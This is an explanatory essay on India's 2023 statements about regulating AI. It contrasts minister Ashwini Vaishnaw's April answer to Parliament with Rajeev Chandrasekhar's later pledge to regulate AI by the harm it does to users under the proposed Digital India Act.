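# Rajeev Chandrasekhar and India's 2023 shift from no AI law to regulating AI for user harm

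## What the government told Parliament in April 2023

On 5 April 2023 Ashwini Vaishnaw, India's minister for electronics and information technology, told the Lok Sabha, the lower house of Parliament, that the government was not considering a law on artificial intelligence. That June his junior minister, Rajeev Chandrasekhar, said that India would regulate AI to protect its "digital nagriks" (digital citizens, the government's term for Indian internet users) from harm. Some commentators called this a U-turn, but whether it was one depends a good deal on the exact wording of Vaishnaw's statement.

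### The ministry and the law it already had

The Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY) regulates technology for the Indian government. From July 2021, Vaishnaw headed it as cabinet minister, and Chandrasekhar, a former telecoms entrepreneur, served under him as Minister of State. A Minister of State is a junior minister who can answer questions and make speeches for the ministry but does not run it. The Lok Sabha's *Bulletin* (2023) also lists Vaishnaw as minister for railways and for communications.

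MeitY's main instrument is still the Information Technology Act of 2000 (the IT Act), which predates today's chatbots. Its best-known provision for online platforms is section 79, the "safe harbour", which protects a platform from liability for what its users post. The protection applies only if the platform does not start the transmission, choose who receives it or alter its contents. The platform must also follow the ministry's due-diligence rules and take down unlawful material when a court or the government orders it to.

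A system that composes its own text fits this scheme badly, because the words in a chatbot's reply are not clearly another user's. Mohanty and Sahu (2024), in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, a study for the think tank Carnegie India, found that lawyers shared this concern. The Act sorts online services into intermediaries and publishers, and one lawyer told them these definitions were "being stretched too thin" when applied to AI.

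In a written reply to the Rajya Sabha, the upper house, Chandrasekhar said that India had no specific regulation for generative AI, the kind that produces text or images. But he added that laws and policies on privacy, data protection, intellectual property and cyber security governed its development and use. The government's Press Information Bureau released the reply.

### The policy behind the answer

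India had only advice on AI in particular. In June 2018 NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank, published a National Strategy for Artificial Intelligence under the slogan "AI for All". It was mainly a plan for getting AI built and used, especially in health, agriculture, education, cities and transport, though it also discussed bias, privacy and opacity. From 2021 NITI Aayog published a series of papers called "Responsible AI for All", which set out principles such as safety, equality, transparency and accountability, and then ways to apply them. NITI Aayog cannot make rules, and nobody faced a penalty for ignoring the papers.

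Chandrasekhar drew on both documents in a written reply to the Rajya Sabha on 10 February 2023, which ETV Bharat's *Use of AI raises ethical concerns* (2023) reported. A member had asked whether the government knew of a survey by the consultancy Capgemini, cited by NITI Aayog, in which 85 per cent of the Indian organisations polled had encountered ethical concerns from using AI. Chandrasekhar said it did. He called AI a "kinetic enabler" of the digital economy, but said the government was worried about biased and discriminatory decisions, privacy violations, opaque systems, and uncertainty about who is responsible for the harm they cause.

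He offered soft remedies and proposed no legislation. Central and state agencies had begun to standardise responsible AI and spread good practice. The Telecommunication Engineering Centre, a government standards body, had drafted a method for rating the fairness of AI systems, and evaluators could also apply it to text chatbots.

### The answer of 5 April

Shyam Singh Yadav, an opposition member for Jaunpur in Uttar Pradesh, asked the question in April. Inc42's *Despite Concerns And Risks, No Plans To Regulate AI* names him as the asker. The Lok Sabha Secretariat's *Lok Sabha Debate* (2023) shows the chair opening Question Hour by calling Starred Question 461 in his name, which was almost certainly the AI question. A minister answers a starred question aloud, and members may then ask follow-up questions.

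Vaishnaw's reply reached the House only on paper, and no member got to question him about it, because the House adjourned at 11.02, a minute after opposition members walked to the front of the chamber. Early adjournments were normal at the time. Factly's *Parliament Review* found that the House did not work for more than an hour on any day in the second half of that session.

The printed debate omits the text of the written answers, and the Lok Sabha Secretariat refers readers to a master copy in the parliamentary library. The widely quoted wording comes from news agencies, chiefly the Press Trust of India (PTI), whose report Business Standard published that night as *Govt not considering to regulate artificial intelligence growth* (2023). A second agency, IANS, gave the key sentence in the same words the next morning, so there is little reason to doubt it.

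According to PTI, Vaishnaw noted that NITI Aayog had published its papers on responsible AI, but said the government was "not considering bringing a law or regulating the growth of artificial intelligence" in India.

He acknowledged the same AI risks that Chandrasekhar had listed in February, in nearly the same words and with the same reference to the 2018 strategy. The passage looks like standard ministry text that either minister could use.

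Yadav had asked about regulation, but most of Vaishnaw's answer described industrial policy. He offered standards and best practice in place of a law, then gave a long list of things the government was building. The largest was AIRAWAT, a trial of a shared computing platform for laboratories, start-ups and industry. Its machine ran at 200 petaflops, or 200 thousand trillion calculations a second, and the government planned to expand it fivefold. The National Informatics Centre, the government's IT arm, had smaller AI machines in Delhi and Kolkata. Inc42 also listed a retraining programme for IT workers, a portal with about 601,000 sets of government data, language tools and a fund for 10,000 start-ups. Only a draft policy on access to data came close to regulation, and public consultation on it had closed.

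An answer like this commits a government to less than the headlines implied. It is a reliable guide to the official position on the day, because a minister who misleads the House can face a privilege complaint. A standing committee of the Lok Sabha also collects the assurances ministers give and follows up with ministries that have not kept them. Even the phrase "under consideration" can count as an assurance. But "not considering" leaves the committee nothing to follow up, and the government can still start considering a law the following week.

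### Two ways to read one sentence

Vaishnaw's sentence is ambiguous. On a narrow reading, "the growth of artificial intelligence" applies to both halves, and he meant that the government would not hold back AI's growth, by legislation or otherwise. On a broad reading, he made two separate denials, the first being that there would be no law on AI for any purpose.

Yadav's question supports the narrow reading. According to PTI, he asked what the government was doing to regulate the growth of AI, and Vaishnaw may simply have repeated the phrase. But the word "However" counts against that reading, because Vaishnaw was contrasting the lack of a law with NITI Aayog's papers. Those papers are about how AI should behave and contain little on how fast it should spread, so the contrast makes sense only if the missing law is one on responsible AI.

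The broad reading is probably the more natural one, but it covers less than it seems to. In Indian parliamentary usage, bringing a law means introducing a bill. Vaishnaw did not rule out applying existing law to AI, or issuing new due-diligence rules under the IT Act, which the ministry can do without a new statute. He also did not mention the Digital India Act, the proposed replacement for the IT Act, although the ministry had begun consulting on it in March. Mohanty and Sahu point out that the blueprint for that consultation referred to the "regulation of high-risk AI systems".

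Most of the press took the broad reading and often widened it further. The news agencies kept the word "growth", and IANS merged the two halves in Lokmat Times' *Not considering law to regulate AI growth in country* (2023), a wording close to the narrow reading. Other outlets dropped the word. Inc42's headline included "No Plans To Regulate AI", and abroad Gizmodo ran *India Says It Won't Regulate AI* (2023). By the end of the year, GZERO Media's *Should India roll the dice on AI regulation?* gave the April position as India "would not regulate AI at all", which Vaishnaw had not said on either reading.

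Chandrasekhar also answered a separate question about ChatGPT that day. PTI, in a report the Deccan Herald also carried, said he described it as a large language model launched by OpenAI and added that, despite progress, "there are still many challenges with these types of models". He also promoted IndiaAI, the national AI programme. Neither PTI nor Inc42 reported any comment from him for or against regulation. This reply is the only basis for comparing his position in April with his position in June, and it provides little evidence.

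### Why the answer drew attention

A dry parliamentary reply made news abroad because of when it appeared. In late March the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, had published an open letter asking laboratories to pause for at least six months the training of any model stronger than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest. Elon Musk and the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak signed it, and Sansad TV, the Indian Parliament's channel, took up the debate. On 31 March Italy's data protection authority ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and OpenAI shut ChatGPT off there for about four weeks. The European Union was negotiating its AI Act, while India seemed to be moving away from regulation.

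On 3 April PTI also reported an open letter in India from Sridhar Vembu, chief executive of the software company Zoho, Sharad Sharma of the technology think tank iSPIRT, and Rajiv Kumar, who had been NITI Aayog's vice-chairman when it wrote the 2018 strategy. They accepted that a developing country needs AI but warned, as quoted in Telematics Wire's *India*, that powerful AI could be the "harbinger of chaotic – and potentially catastrophic" change, and that it would put millions of jobs at risk. Accounts differ on how much action they wanted. Telematics Wire described a call for a debate on using AI for national goals, whereas Inc42 reported that Vembu asked the government to regulate at once and curb any AI monopolies.

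Vaishnaw's answer was probably not a reply to all this, though Inc42 more or less treated it as one. Members of the Lok Sabha submit their questions at least two weeks ahead, so Yadav's question predated the Italian order and Vembu's letter. The ministry could have adjusted its draft in the last few days, but the passage on risks was two months old, and the parts of the answer that PTI reported don't mention a pause, a ban or lost jobs.

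### The case for a law and the case against

The government's reason for holding off on a law was economic. IANS reported that MeitY's reply called AI a strategic area and expected it to have a "kinetic effect" on entrepreneurship and business. Lokmat Times put the number of Indian AI start-ups at more than 1,900. Chandrasekhar had told the Rajya Sabha that about 416,000 people worked in AI, that the sector was growing by 20 to 25 per cent a year, and that AI was forecast to add $957 billion to the economy by 2035. These figures explain why a minister would worry about damaging the sector, but they are not evidence that a law would damage it, and the reports of the answer give no estimate of what a law would cost.

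People outside the government offered arguments for its position. In Analytics India Magazine's *India Backs Off on AI Regulation. But Why?* experts warned that too much bureaucracy could stifle startups in a fast-moving field. Gizmodo suggested that American opponents of regulation could now cite India as they had long cited China. Those opponents, including former Google chief Eric Schmidt, had argued that China would win if the United States slowed down. The same argument could be made about any rival country and against any rule, which is a reason to be wary of it. Mehra (2023) made a better argument that August in *India Can Afford to Wait and Watch Before Regulating Artificial Intelligence*, saying that a comprehensive law written in a hurry would soon be out of date.

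On the other side were the fears of Vembu and his co-signatories about jobs and monopolies, and the government's own list of risks. Vaishnaw had conceded that AI systems discriminate, invade privacy and leave it unclear who is responsible for harm. Standards and best practice help with the first two if companies choose to adopt them. They do little for the third, because settling who is liable takes a statute or a court, not a think tank's principles. The ministry's answer accurately described the problem facing someone wrongly refused a loan by a lender's software, but it offered no new way to get the decision corrected.

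## Chandrasekhar's plan to regulate AI by the harm it does to users

Four weeks before the April answer, Chandrasekhar took an outline of the Digital India Act to Bengaluru. His plan for AI was one part of the proposed law. The outline listed "rights against automated decision making" among the rights of internet users, which might have helped a borrower wrongly refused a loan by software.

### The Bengaluru consultation

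Chandrasekhar held the consultation on 9 March 2023 with a slide deck rather than a draft bill. *Proposed Digital India Act, 2023* (2023) consists mostly of headings and short notes. It is a good guide to the subjects MeitY had in mind but gives little indication of what the law would require.

The case for replacing the IT Act rested on its age. According to the slides, 5.5 million Indians were online in 2000, and the law had to deal with one type of intermediary (a service that carries or hosts what other people post). By 2023, 850 million were online and there were many types of intermediary. MeitY counted AI as one. An annexe listed the IT Act's faults, including its lack of adequate rules for assessing high-risk automated decisions.

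AI comes up in several places in the slides, and the entries do not obviously fit together. Under "Open Internet", MeitY promised to safeguard innovation in AI, robotics, blockchain, quantum computing and virtual reality. Under "Online Safety and Trust", it proposed to define and regulate high-risk AI systems through a legal framework with quality testing, which would also examine ad targeting and content moderation. Another slide called for algorithmic transparency and periodic risk assessments by digital companies. The ninth of the Act's ten planned headings was "Emerging Technologies, Risks and Guard Rails". Five days later, the law firm Khaitan & Co (2023) told clients that developing and deploying AI might face "rigorous requirements", which was a reasonable guess.

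MeitY's strictest proposal was to regulate spy-camera glasses and other invasive wearables before they reached the market, with identity checks on buyers and criminal penalties. In PTI's report, published by Business Standard as *Rules for invasive gadgets likely under Digital India Act*, Chandrasekhar asks what the law should do when somebody walks into a room with such a device and starts filming. These controls would apply before anyone had been harmed, so they fit awkwardly with his later statements on AI.

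The slides include the question "Should there be 'Safe Harbour' at all for intermediaries?" The Hindu reported Chandrasekhar's reasoning that platforms had become "functionally very different from each other" and needed different guardrails. In an interview quoted by The Leaflet, he went further and proposed that the new Act drop the section 79 protection completely. Khaitan & Co, however, expected platforms to keep the protection as long as they met the obligations set for their type.

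If the law treated a chatbot's maker as an intermediary and kept safe harbour, the maker would gain a protection it may not have now. If it abolished safe harbour, the maker could be liable for whatever the chatbot produced. The slides listed AI among the intermediaries but left open whether to keep safe harbour.

They also show that the plan was still at an early stage. The drafting team was the Minister of State, officials, government lawyers and two outside experts, and a note would go to the Cabinet only after a draft and further consultation. Vaishnaw did not mention the Act in April, which was consistent with earlier ministerial answers to Parliament, where the digital-rights group Internet Freedom Foundation (IFF) had found no mention of it, as reported in Save Our Privacy's *Many mysteries of 'Digital India Bill'*.

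### From Mumbai to the BJP headquarters

Chandrasekhar held the second consultation in Mumbai on 23 May, with about 300 people, more than half of them online. He said the government would regulate AI and other emerging technologies only "through the prism of user harm" and would not ban any innovation unless it was linked to such harm (Financial Express, 2023). The bill would set out "no-go areas". In The Hindu's *Digital India Bill draft to be released in June*, he described this as "our thinking at the moment" and said the guardrails would be for high-risk AI systems.

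He told the same audience that he was not a "big fan" of regulating emerging technologies, according to Businessworld. But the Act would let other regulators add their own safeguards, and he named the Reserve Bank of India, which supervises lenders, and the Securities and Exchange Board of India, which supervises the stock market. The borrower might therefore have been helped by both a general duty in the Act and a banking rule. The Statesman reported that there would be no separate AI legislation, that part of the Act would deal with "high-risk and deep fake AI", and, confusingly, that the government was "not going to regulate AI". The next day PTI reported that the Act would have a chapter on emerging technologies, which matches the ninth heading in the Bengaluru slides.

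On 9 June, Chandrasekhar took a harder tone at a press conference on nine years of Narendra Modi's government, held at the Delhi headquarters of the governing Bharatiya Janata Party (BJP). "We will not allow platforms harming digital nagriks," he said, according to a PTI report that Udayavani published as *Govt will regulate AI, other tech from perspective of harm* (2023). Platforms operating in India would have to mitigate user harm. *India Will Regulate AI, Says MoS Rajeev Chandrasekhar* (Jose, 2023) quotes him as adding that otherwise "they will not be allowed to operate". Business Today's *'Will regulate AI,' says MoS IT Rajeev Chandrasekhar on Digital India Bill* confirms that he expected the Digital India Bill to include the rules on AI.

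Chandrasekhar was speaking at a party event, so some of his rhetoric is best discounted. He blamed section 79 on the Congress-led government that the BJP had replaced in 2014. But the IT Act had contained a narrower section 79 since 2000, when a BJP-led coalition was in power, and the Congress-led government widened it in 2008. Most of the substance repeated what he had said in Mumbai, though in June he added the threat of exclusion.

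Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, had just visited India and met Modi. In Mumbai, Chandrasekhar had praised Altman's testimony to the US Congress in favour of limits on the AI industry. But he rejected Altman's idea of a single global regulator, saying that India had its own experts and views.

### How the approach would work

Together, these statements roughly describe a rule under which a company could release AI in India without asking permission. If the AI harmed Indian internet users, the company would have to reduce the harm, or the government would shut the company out of the country.

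Looking at AI through a "prism of user harm" could mean acting only after someone is injured, or it could mean using likely injuries to decide which rules to write in advance. On the first and simplest reading, an AI system that harms nobody would face no regulation, however powerful it is. But much of what Chandrasekhar proposed would apply earlier, including quality tests, risk assessments and no-go areas, which governments impose because they expect harm. The two readings lead to very different laws, and he moved between them without remarking on it.

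NDTV's *Digital India Bill To Ban 11 Types Of Content* (2023) reports that the bill would legally oblige platforms to keep themselves safe and trusted, which Chandrasekhar called "the responsibility of the online platform". Small companies might face lighter obligations. The slides mention obligations for "significant digital operators", and in Mumbai he pointed out that other recent technology laws gave start-ups exemptions or extra time, then promised not to make life difficult for them.

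The penalties mentioned in the slides would be proportionate but also a deterrent, and the most severe would be exclusion from India. Everything else remains allowed, including research, new products, and any use of AI that a sectoral regulator has not restricted.

India's online gaming rules probably best show how this would have worked, since Chandrasekhar said, in Jose's account, that India would regulate AI much as it had other emerging technologies. MeitY introduced the gaming rules under the IT Act on 6 April 2023, the day after the April answer. They created a new class of intermediary and left self-regulatory bodies to approve permissible games. The industry had 90 days to form these bodies, and until then the government would decide which games were permissible. In *Parliamentarians' Guide to Digital Rights in India*, a briefing for the IFF, Panjiar and Jaiswal (2023) objected that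 MeitY had never explained why it needed the new class, and called the self-regulation model flawed.

### A deepfake app, from release to exclusion

A foreign company might build an app that turns a single photograph of a person into a realistic video and offer it in India through the usual app stores.

On the most liberal reading of the Mumbai statements, the company could simply release the app. But Chandrasekhar had singled out deepfakes as a subject for the Act, and the slides included quality testing for high-risk systems. No published text specified whether the app would need a test before release, who would run it, or what made a system high-risk.

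A customer might also use the app to make a pornographic video of a colleague and post it on a social network. The harm is very clear, and the slides mention revenge porn by name. But the colleague is not a user of the app and may not be on the social network either. Chandrasekhar surely meant to protect people in her position, but no text extended "user harm" to people who are not users. It was also unsettled how many such videos it would take for the harm to count against the app as well as the customer, and who would decide. The slides proposed a specialised body to adjudicate online offences but did not specify its powers.

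The social network has the clearest duty to act. It must take the video down when ordered to or lose its safe harbour. NDTV reported in March that the government regarded safe harbour as something platforms "earned" by removing content flagged as harmful. The app maker's duty is less clear, because it would depend on whether the law treated the maker as an intermediary and on whether intermediaries kept any safe harbour. The slides left both questions open.

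If the duty does reach the maker, the maker cannot delete a video from someone else's website, but it could block nudity, watermark every video, or check that the face in the photograph belongs to the customer. These measures differ considerably in cost and effectiveness. A watermark, for example, does little for a woman whose colleagues have already watched the video. Chandrasekhar set no standard for what counted as mitigation and no deadline for it.

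If the maker does nothing, the government excludes the app. Section 69A of the IT Act already allows blocking on listed grounds such as national security and public order. In its *Parliamentarian's Guide to Digital Rights* (2024), the Internet Freedom Foundation complains that the government gave neither a reasoned order nor a prior hearing to 14 messaging apps it reportedly banned in May 2023. The Digital India Act could have added user harm to the grounds for blocking and a fair hearing to the procedure, but no published text committed the government to either. Blocking also doesn't work when people have downloaded the underlying model and run it on their own computers, because there is no platform to exclude.

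### His view of AI and jobs

Chandrasekhar's relaxed attitude to new AI products makes more sense given what he thought AI could do. On 9 June he described it as task-oriented and unable to reason. He said it would not threaten jobs in the next few years but might after five to seven years.

The claim about ability is out of date. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), an update from the evaluation group METR, found rapid improvement in the abilities that AI research requires, although models remained weaker at tasks requiring judgement than at coding, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The forecast about jobs is harder to assess because the earliest date he gave for a threat was 2028.

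The user-harm approach would have done little to protect jobs. A call-centre worker whose employer replaces her with a chatbot is harmed by AI, but not as a user of it. Vembu and his co-signatories had raised the fear in April that AI would put millions out of work. The approach does not cover such job losses unless "user harm" means something much broader than it appears to.

### The missing definition

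Nobody outside the ministry knew what it meant by harm. Before the Bengaluru meeting, the IFF had tried to work out from press reports what the bill might cover. Its list starts in July 2022 with AI, blockchain, "deliberate" misinformation and doxxing (publishing someone's private details). By late January 2023 it had grown to include the metaverse, quantum computing, e-commerce, fact-checking portals, online gaming, digital fraud, identity theft and gaslighting. A later version ran to June 2023 and, according to Index on Censorship's *Looking forward* (2024), included religious incitement and "apps that have addictive impact". The list mixes technologies, industries and injuries, so it is hard to derive a definition of harm from it. The IFF asked the ministry to set out its own conception in a white paper.

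The March slides give examples of harm such as catfishing (luring people with a false identity), trolling and phishing, nearly all of which predate modern AI. Tejasi Panjiar and Prateek Waghre of the IFF complained in Frontline that the ministry had listed examples without sharing its assessment of them, and doubted that a single framework could handle so many different problems.

Chandrasekhar came closest to defining user harm on 9 June, when he told NDTV there were "11 things that we don't want on social media". They came from the existing IT Rules and include child sexual abuse material, impersonation, malware, misleading content, copyright infringement, and content against India's unity and integrity. A deepfake would usually count as impersonation. But copyright infringement harms the copyright owner, and the last item protects the state, so this is not really a list of harms to users.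 It also wouldn't help the rejected borrower, because a biased lending decision isn't content.

The vagueness mattered more because, under Chandrasekhar's plan, the definition of harm would determine what companies and people posting online could lawfully do. Index on Censorship quotes him explaining in Bengaluru that the Act would make illegal what was "currently legal but harmful".

Chandrasekhar wanted a broad statute that would not date quickly. "22 years in the internet age is like three centuries," he said in 2022, and he wanted the new law to last for ten. The slides therefore propose an "evolvable" law, in which Parliament enacts principles and the ministry adds rules that it can change quickly. This argument has some merit, since a law that listed the harms of AI in 2021 would probably have missed most of what people worried about after ChatGPT. Rohit Kumar of the consultancy TQH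 was alarmed by the talk of removing safe harbour, but he told The Hindu that it was good to see the government consider replacing a patchwork of regulations with a structure based on principles.

Critics replied that rules made by a ministry are not debated as a bill is. Waghre told Scroll that two other recent technology bills had centralised authority and given officials wide discretion to prescribe rules, and he expected this to continue. Panjiar and Jaiswal added that the government had amended the 2021 IT Rules without ever laying those rules before the Lok Sabha, though parliamentary procedure requires it.

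The need for flexibility is a good reason to leave the details to rules, but a much weaker reason to leave the definition of harm out of the law, since that definition is the central principle of a user-harm approach. Parliament could define harm in general terms, including whose harm counts and how serious it must be, and still let the ministry update the examples every year. The ministry could also have explained its thinking without a finished bill, as the British government did when it published a white paper on online harms in April 2019, two years before its draft Online Safety Bill.

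A draft would have answered many of these questions, and Chandrasekhar kept promising one. In April 2022 he expected to publish a proposal as early as May. That October he predicted a text for discussion by early 2023. In Bengaluru he told PTI that the draft was likely in April, and in Mumbai he promised it for the first week of June. On 9 June he said consultations would begin later that month. A year later Index on Censorship was still waiting for a draft and had "no way of knowing what harms the DIA will contain".

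## Whether the two positions contradict each other

### The case for a U-turn

Anurag Mehra, a professor of chemical engineering and policy at the Indian Institute of Technology Bombay, argued on 2 August 2023 that India had "swung between extremes". He wrote that the government had said in April that it would not regulate AI, in the hope of encouraging innovation. Two months later, MeitY indicated that it would regulate AI through the Digital India Act.

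*Proposed Digital India Act, 2023*, a set of slides dated 9 March, included a plan to regulate high-risk AI. If the two positions conflict, they already did when Vaishnaw answered in April. A change of mind between April and June is therefore not the likeliest explanation, although that is how it would have looked to a newspaper reader.

Mehra's article also exists in two versions, with a small but important difference in wording. AsiaGlobal Online's version has Chandrasekhar "explaining the U-turn", which suggests that he admitted to one. PTI's version, in Udayavani's *Why India can afford to wait and watch before regulating AI* (2023), has him "taking a U-turn", which is only Mehra's judgement. Both versions then quote his remark about the "prism of user harm", which doesn't mention April.

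Mehra agreed with the new goal, calling a "risk-based, no-harm" approach the right one, and objected mainly to haste. He advised India to wait to see how European and American rules turned out, and meanwhile to list the specific harms that AI might do in India. Existing agencies could then deal with each harm, or the government could write a narrow regulation for it. For the borrower wrongly refused a loan, that would probably mean a rule from the Reserve Bank.

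This was good advice, not least because a catalogue would have supplied the definition of harm that the ministry never published. The seven working groups that the government had set up under the IndiaAI programme could have written it, since their tasks included identifying regulatory issues. Their reports were due in mid-June, but Mehra noted in August that they were still not public. The advice works less well for harms that no agency handles. Mehra himself worried about low-skilled workers whose routine tasks AI could already perform, and it is unclear which regulator they would turn to.

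### Opposite headlines from one policy

The argument that the two positions are consistent relies on what Chandrasekhar said before and after the June press conference. "We are not going to regulate AI but we will create guardrails," he told the Mumbai consultation on 23 May, according to Greater Kashmir. He said there would be "no separate legislation" and that part of the Digital India Act would instead cover high-risk AI.

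Yet Financial Express' *New Tech to Face Regulation Wall in User Harm Cases* (2023) quotes him as saying at the same event, "We intend to regulate AI through the prism of user harm." BW Businessworld also reported that he would regulate AI, though only to prevent such harm. He evidently used "regulate" in two senses, so a headline could quote either statement accurately. When he said he would not regulate AI, he seems to have meant that he would not restrict the technology itself. The regulation he did intend would put legal duties on the companies that supply it.

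On 10 July Chandrasekhar gave the news agency IANS a clearer version, which appeared in OrissaPOST's *Won't regulate AI, will create guardrails to curb AI user harm* (2023). He said the government would "not regulate use cases" but would regulate the harm AI did to users, through guardrails that "create the obligation of safe use on all AI platforms". He said this was part of the Digital India Act, which he described as drafted, with a whole section on emerging technologies.

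A "won't regulate" headline appeared a month after a "will regulate" headline, but Chandrasekhar had not loosened the policy in between. He had tightened it in one respect, since the guardrails he promised in May were for high-risk AI, while the July duty applied to every AI platform.

The setting may explain the difference in tone. Chandrasekhar spent much of the July interview promoting IndiaAI, which he wanted start-ups to build on. He said Modi had approved almost 1,000 crore rupees (10 billion) for it. In June he had been telling voters how the government would protect them.

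### Growth and use cases against harm

Vaishnaw had said that the government would not regulate the growth of AI, and Chandrasekhar promised to regulate its harms. A government can do both, just as it can punish dangerous driving without limiting how many cars people buy. The two positions are therefore consistent if the April answer is read narrowly, so that "growth" applies to the whole sentence. The distinction between growth and harm also fits how both ministers described AI, as a source of jobs and new businesses that also carried risks.

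On 9 June, Chandrasekhar said that platforms would have to mitigate harm or stop operating in India. A legal duty to reduce harm or leave the market is regulation in the ordinary sense. It would also affect growth, since some companies would spend money on complying and others might stay away. Anyone who took the April headlines to mean that AI companies would face no new duties had good reason to feel misled.

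The distinction based on "use cases" is even weaker. The term comes from Chandrasekhar's July interview and does not appear in the sentence that the Deccan Herald and other papers quoted from Vaishnaw in April, so it isn't evidence of what Vaishnaw meant. Chandrasekhar's own plan also covered uses. A "no-go area" is a use that the law forbids, and the extra safeguards he expected from the Reserve Bank and the stock-market regulator would be rules about lending and trading. The borrower's case shows why harms and uses are hard to separate. The harm is a wrongful refusal of credit, and it is difficult to write a rule against it that doesn't also regulate the use of AI to grant credit.

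The European Union's AI Act, still under negotiation in mid-2023, instead sorts AI by what people use it for and how risky that use is. One member who asked the Lok Sabha for an Indian AI law described the European scheme as having four levels of severity. The Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. It treats others as high-risk, including the use of AI to judge whether a person is creditworthy, and requires developers to assess and document those systems before selling them. European law therefore covers the rejected borrower even though the bank is the one using the software. A law about harm to users would cover that borrower only if "user" were read broadly.

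Sorting AI systems by use also has a weakness, because a chatbot has many uses. Mehra pointed out that drafts of the European law contained little about generative AI until ChatGPT was released. Chandrasekhar's "obligation of safe use" would have applied to a chatbot from the start, whatever people did with it.

The contrast is less sharp than Chandrasekhar made it sound, because setting guardrails for high-risk AI means deciding which AI is high-risk, and the obvious way to do that is to look at what it is for. According to Storyboard18, he later wanted countries to agree on worldwide rules instead of each writing its own, which left open whether those rules should start from uses or from harms.

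### A chapter in a wider act against a separate AI law

A better way to reconcile the two positions is to distinguish a separate AI law from AI provisions in a broader law. Vaishnaw's phrase "bringing a law" refers to a bill, and Chandrasekhar said in May that there would be no separate bill on AI. If Vaishnaw meant an AI Act, the two men agreed, and the AI provisions of the Digital India Act were part of a general overhaul of internet law.

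The timing supports this. MeitY presented its plan in March, before the April answer, and Chandrasekhar was still describing much the same plan in July. It seems more likely that Vaishnaw's officials did not count a chapter as "a law" on AI than that the ministry dropped the plan in April and revived it in May.

Later events give a little more support to the view that Chandrasekhar did not overturn the April answer in June 2023. In June 2026 Vaishnaw told PTI that India needed a new law made for AI. Azdhan (2026), in *Ashwini Vaishnaw calls for a new AI Law*, called that a reversal of his 2023 reply to Parliament, and IAPP (2026), an association of privacy professionals, also thought it seemed to contradict the government's earlier stance. If Chandrasekhar had already overturned that reply, Vaishnaw would have had little left to reverse three years later. But these are commentators' impressions,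 and the same press had been quick to see a reversal in June 2023.

Chandrasekhar used the word "separate", but Vaishnaw did not in the sentence PTI reported. A chapter of an act is as much law as a whole act. Exclusion from India would affect the maker of a deepfake app in the same way whichever statute authorised it.

This reading also makes the April answer look not fully candid. Yadav had asked what the government was doing to regulate AI, and the reply, as the press reported it, left out the consultation MeitY had held four weeks earlier.

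Vaishnaw may have had a procedural excuse. On 24 March Chandrasekhar had explained to the Rajya Sabha how a bill is prepared, in a written reply that MeitY's *Digital India Bill* (2023) records. The ministry first consults the public on whether it needs "fresh legislation". It then formulates a proposal, publishes it for comment and takes it to the Cabinet. It gives Parliament notice of a bill only after the Cabinet approves. In early April the Digital India Act had not got past the first stage. Since the Cabinet had no proposal before it, Vaishnaw could say, strictly speaking, that the government was not bringing a law. But he said that the government was not *considering* one, and consulting the public about a law is a way of considering it.

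On balance, the two positions are compatible on whether India would pass an AI Act, but they contradict each other on whether it would regulate AI, unless the April answer was only about the growth of AI.

### A formal answer against spoken remarks

Vaishnaw ran the ministry and answered the House in writing. Chandrasekhar was his junior and made his boldest remarks at consultations, in an interview and at a party event. Where their statements conflict, Vaishnaw's formal answer is better evidence of the government's position, because members of Parliament can hold a minister to it. This helps explain why nobody had to correct the parliamentary record after the June press conference.

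Rank is a reason to trust one statement over the other, but it doesn't make them agree. Under the Indian constitution, the Council of Ministers is collectively responsible to the Lok Sabha, so a junior minister is not supposed to run his own policy. Chandrasekhar was also presenting the ministry's slides, about a bill that its officials were helping to draft.

The setting of a statement probably matters more than the speaker's seniority, since Chandrasekhar was as guarded in writing as Vaishnaw. Eleven days after Chandrasekhar told IANS that the Digital India Act had a section on AI, Vivek Tankha, an opposition member, asked him in the Rajya Sabha for the bill's main provisions. Chandrasekhar replied in MeitY's *Provisions of Digital India Bill and Data Protection Bill* (2023) that the ministry had published no draft for comment, so questions about its contents did "not arise".

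On 6 December, Chandrasekhar again said more in a speech than he did in Parliament. He told the Global Technology Summit, "We have the draft ready," according to Rediff (2023), but two written answers on AI that he gave the Lok Sabha that day did not mention the Act. He was not lying on either occasion, because a ministry can have a draft that it has not published. But anyone who followed only Parliament would have learned less than someone who read the newspapers. Some of the apparent difference between his April and June positions comes from comparing a written answer with a speech.

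### What Parliament heard afterwards

From August 2023 to February 2024, Chandrasekhar gave Parliament at least seven written answers on AI. He did not withdraw or repeat the April answer in any of those seven.

The earliest reply, given on the day Mehra's article appeared, was to Sukanta Majumdar, who had asked whether ministries check the government's AI systems before deploying them. Chandrasekhar said in MeitY's *AI Solution* (2023) that the National Informatics Centre assesses whether the data is good enough to train a model, but does not publish its reports. He did not discuss a law, and Majumdar had not asked about one. *A Compilation of Parliamentary Questions during Monsoon Session 2023* (2023), by the digital-rights group SFLC.in, lists no question about an AI law, but it is incomplete and also omits Majumdar's question.

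Chandrasekhar came closest to a qualification on 6 December, when he replied to three members who had asked whether the government was contemplating a plan or policy on AI. He said in MeitY's *Problems Arising by the Use of AI* (2023) that emerging technologies needed a framework with guardrails for ethical and safe use, which sounds like the Digital India Act. But he added that the government had "already established a framework" to protect digital nagriks from user harms through the IT Act and its rules, which seems to be a reason not to pass another act.

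The December answer also reuses the ministry's stock passage on bias, privacy and responsibility, down to the sentence about NITI Aayog's papers. In April, the next sentence began with "However" and denied that a law was under consideration. The December answer instead moves on to India's role in the Global Partnership on Artificial Intelligence, an international forum. The ministry may have quietly abandoned the denial, or it may equally have left it out because nobody had explicitly asked about a law. Omitting a sentence from a reused passage is weak evidence of a new policy.

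The other answers rely on existing law. MeitY's *Complaints of Deepfake Technique* (2023) records that when Chandrasekhar was asked on the same day whether the government had enacted a law against deepfakes, he pointed to the IT Rules and to advisories telling platforms to obey them. Two days later, in MeitY's *Threats and Dangers of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he told the Rajya Sabha that the IT Act already protected users from harms caused by information technology, including AI. He listed offences such as identity theft, cheating by impersonation and publishing obscene material. These apply to AI because they apply to anything done with a computer. They would cover someone who uses a deepfake app to impersonate a colleague, but would not help the rejected borrower.

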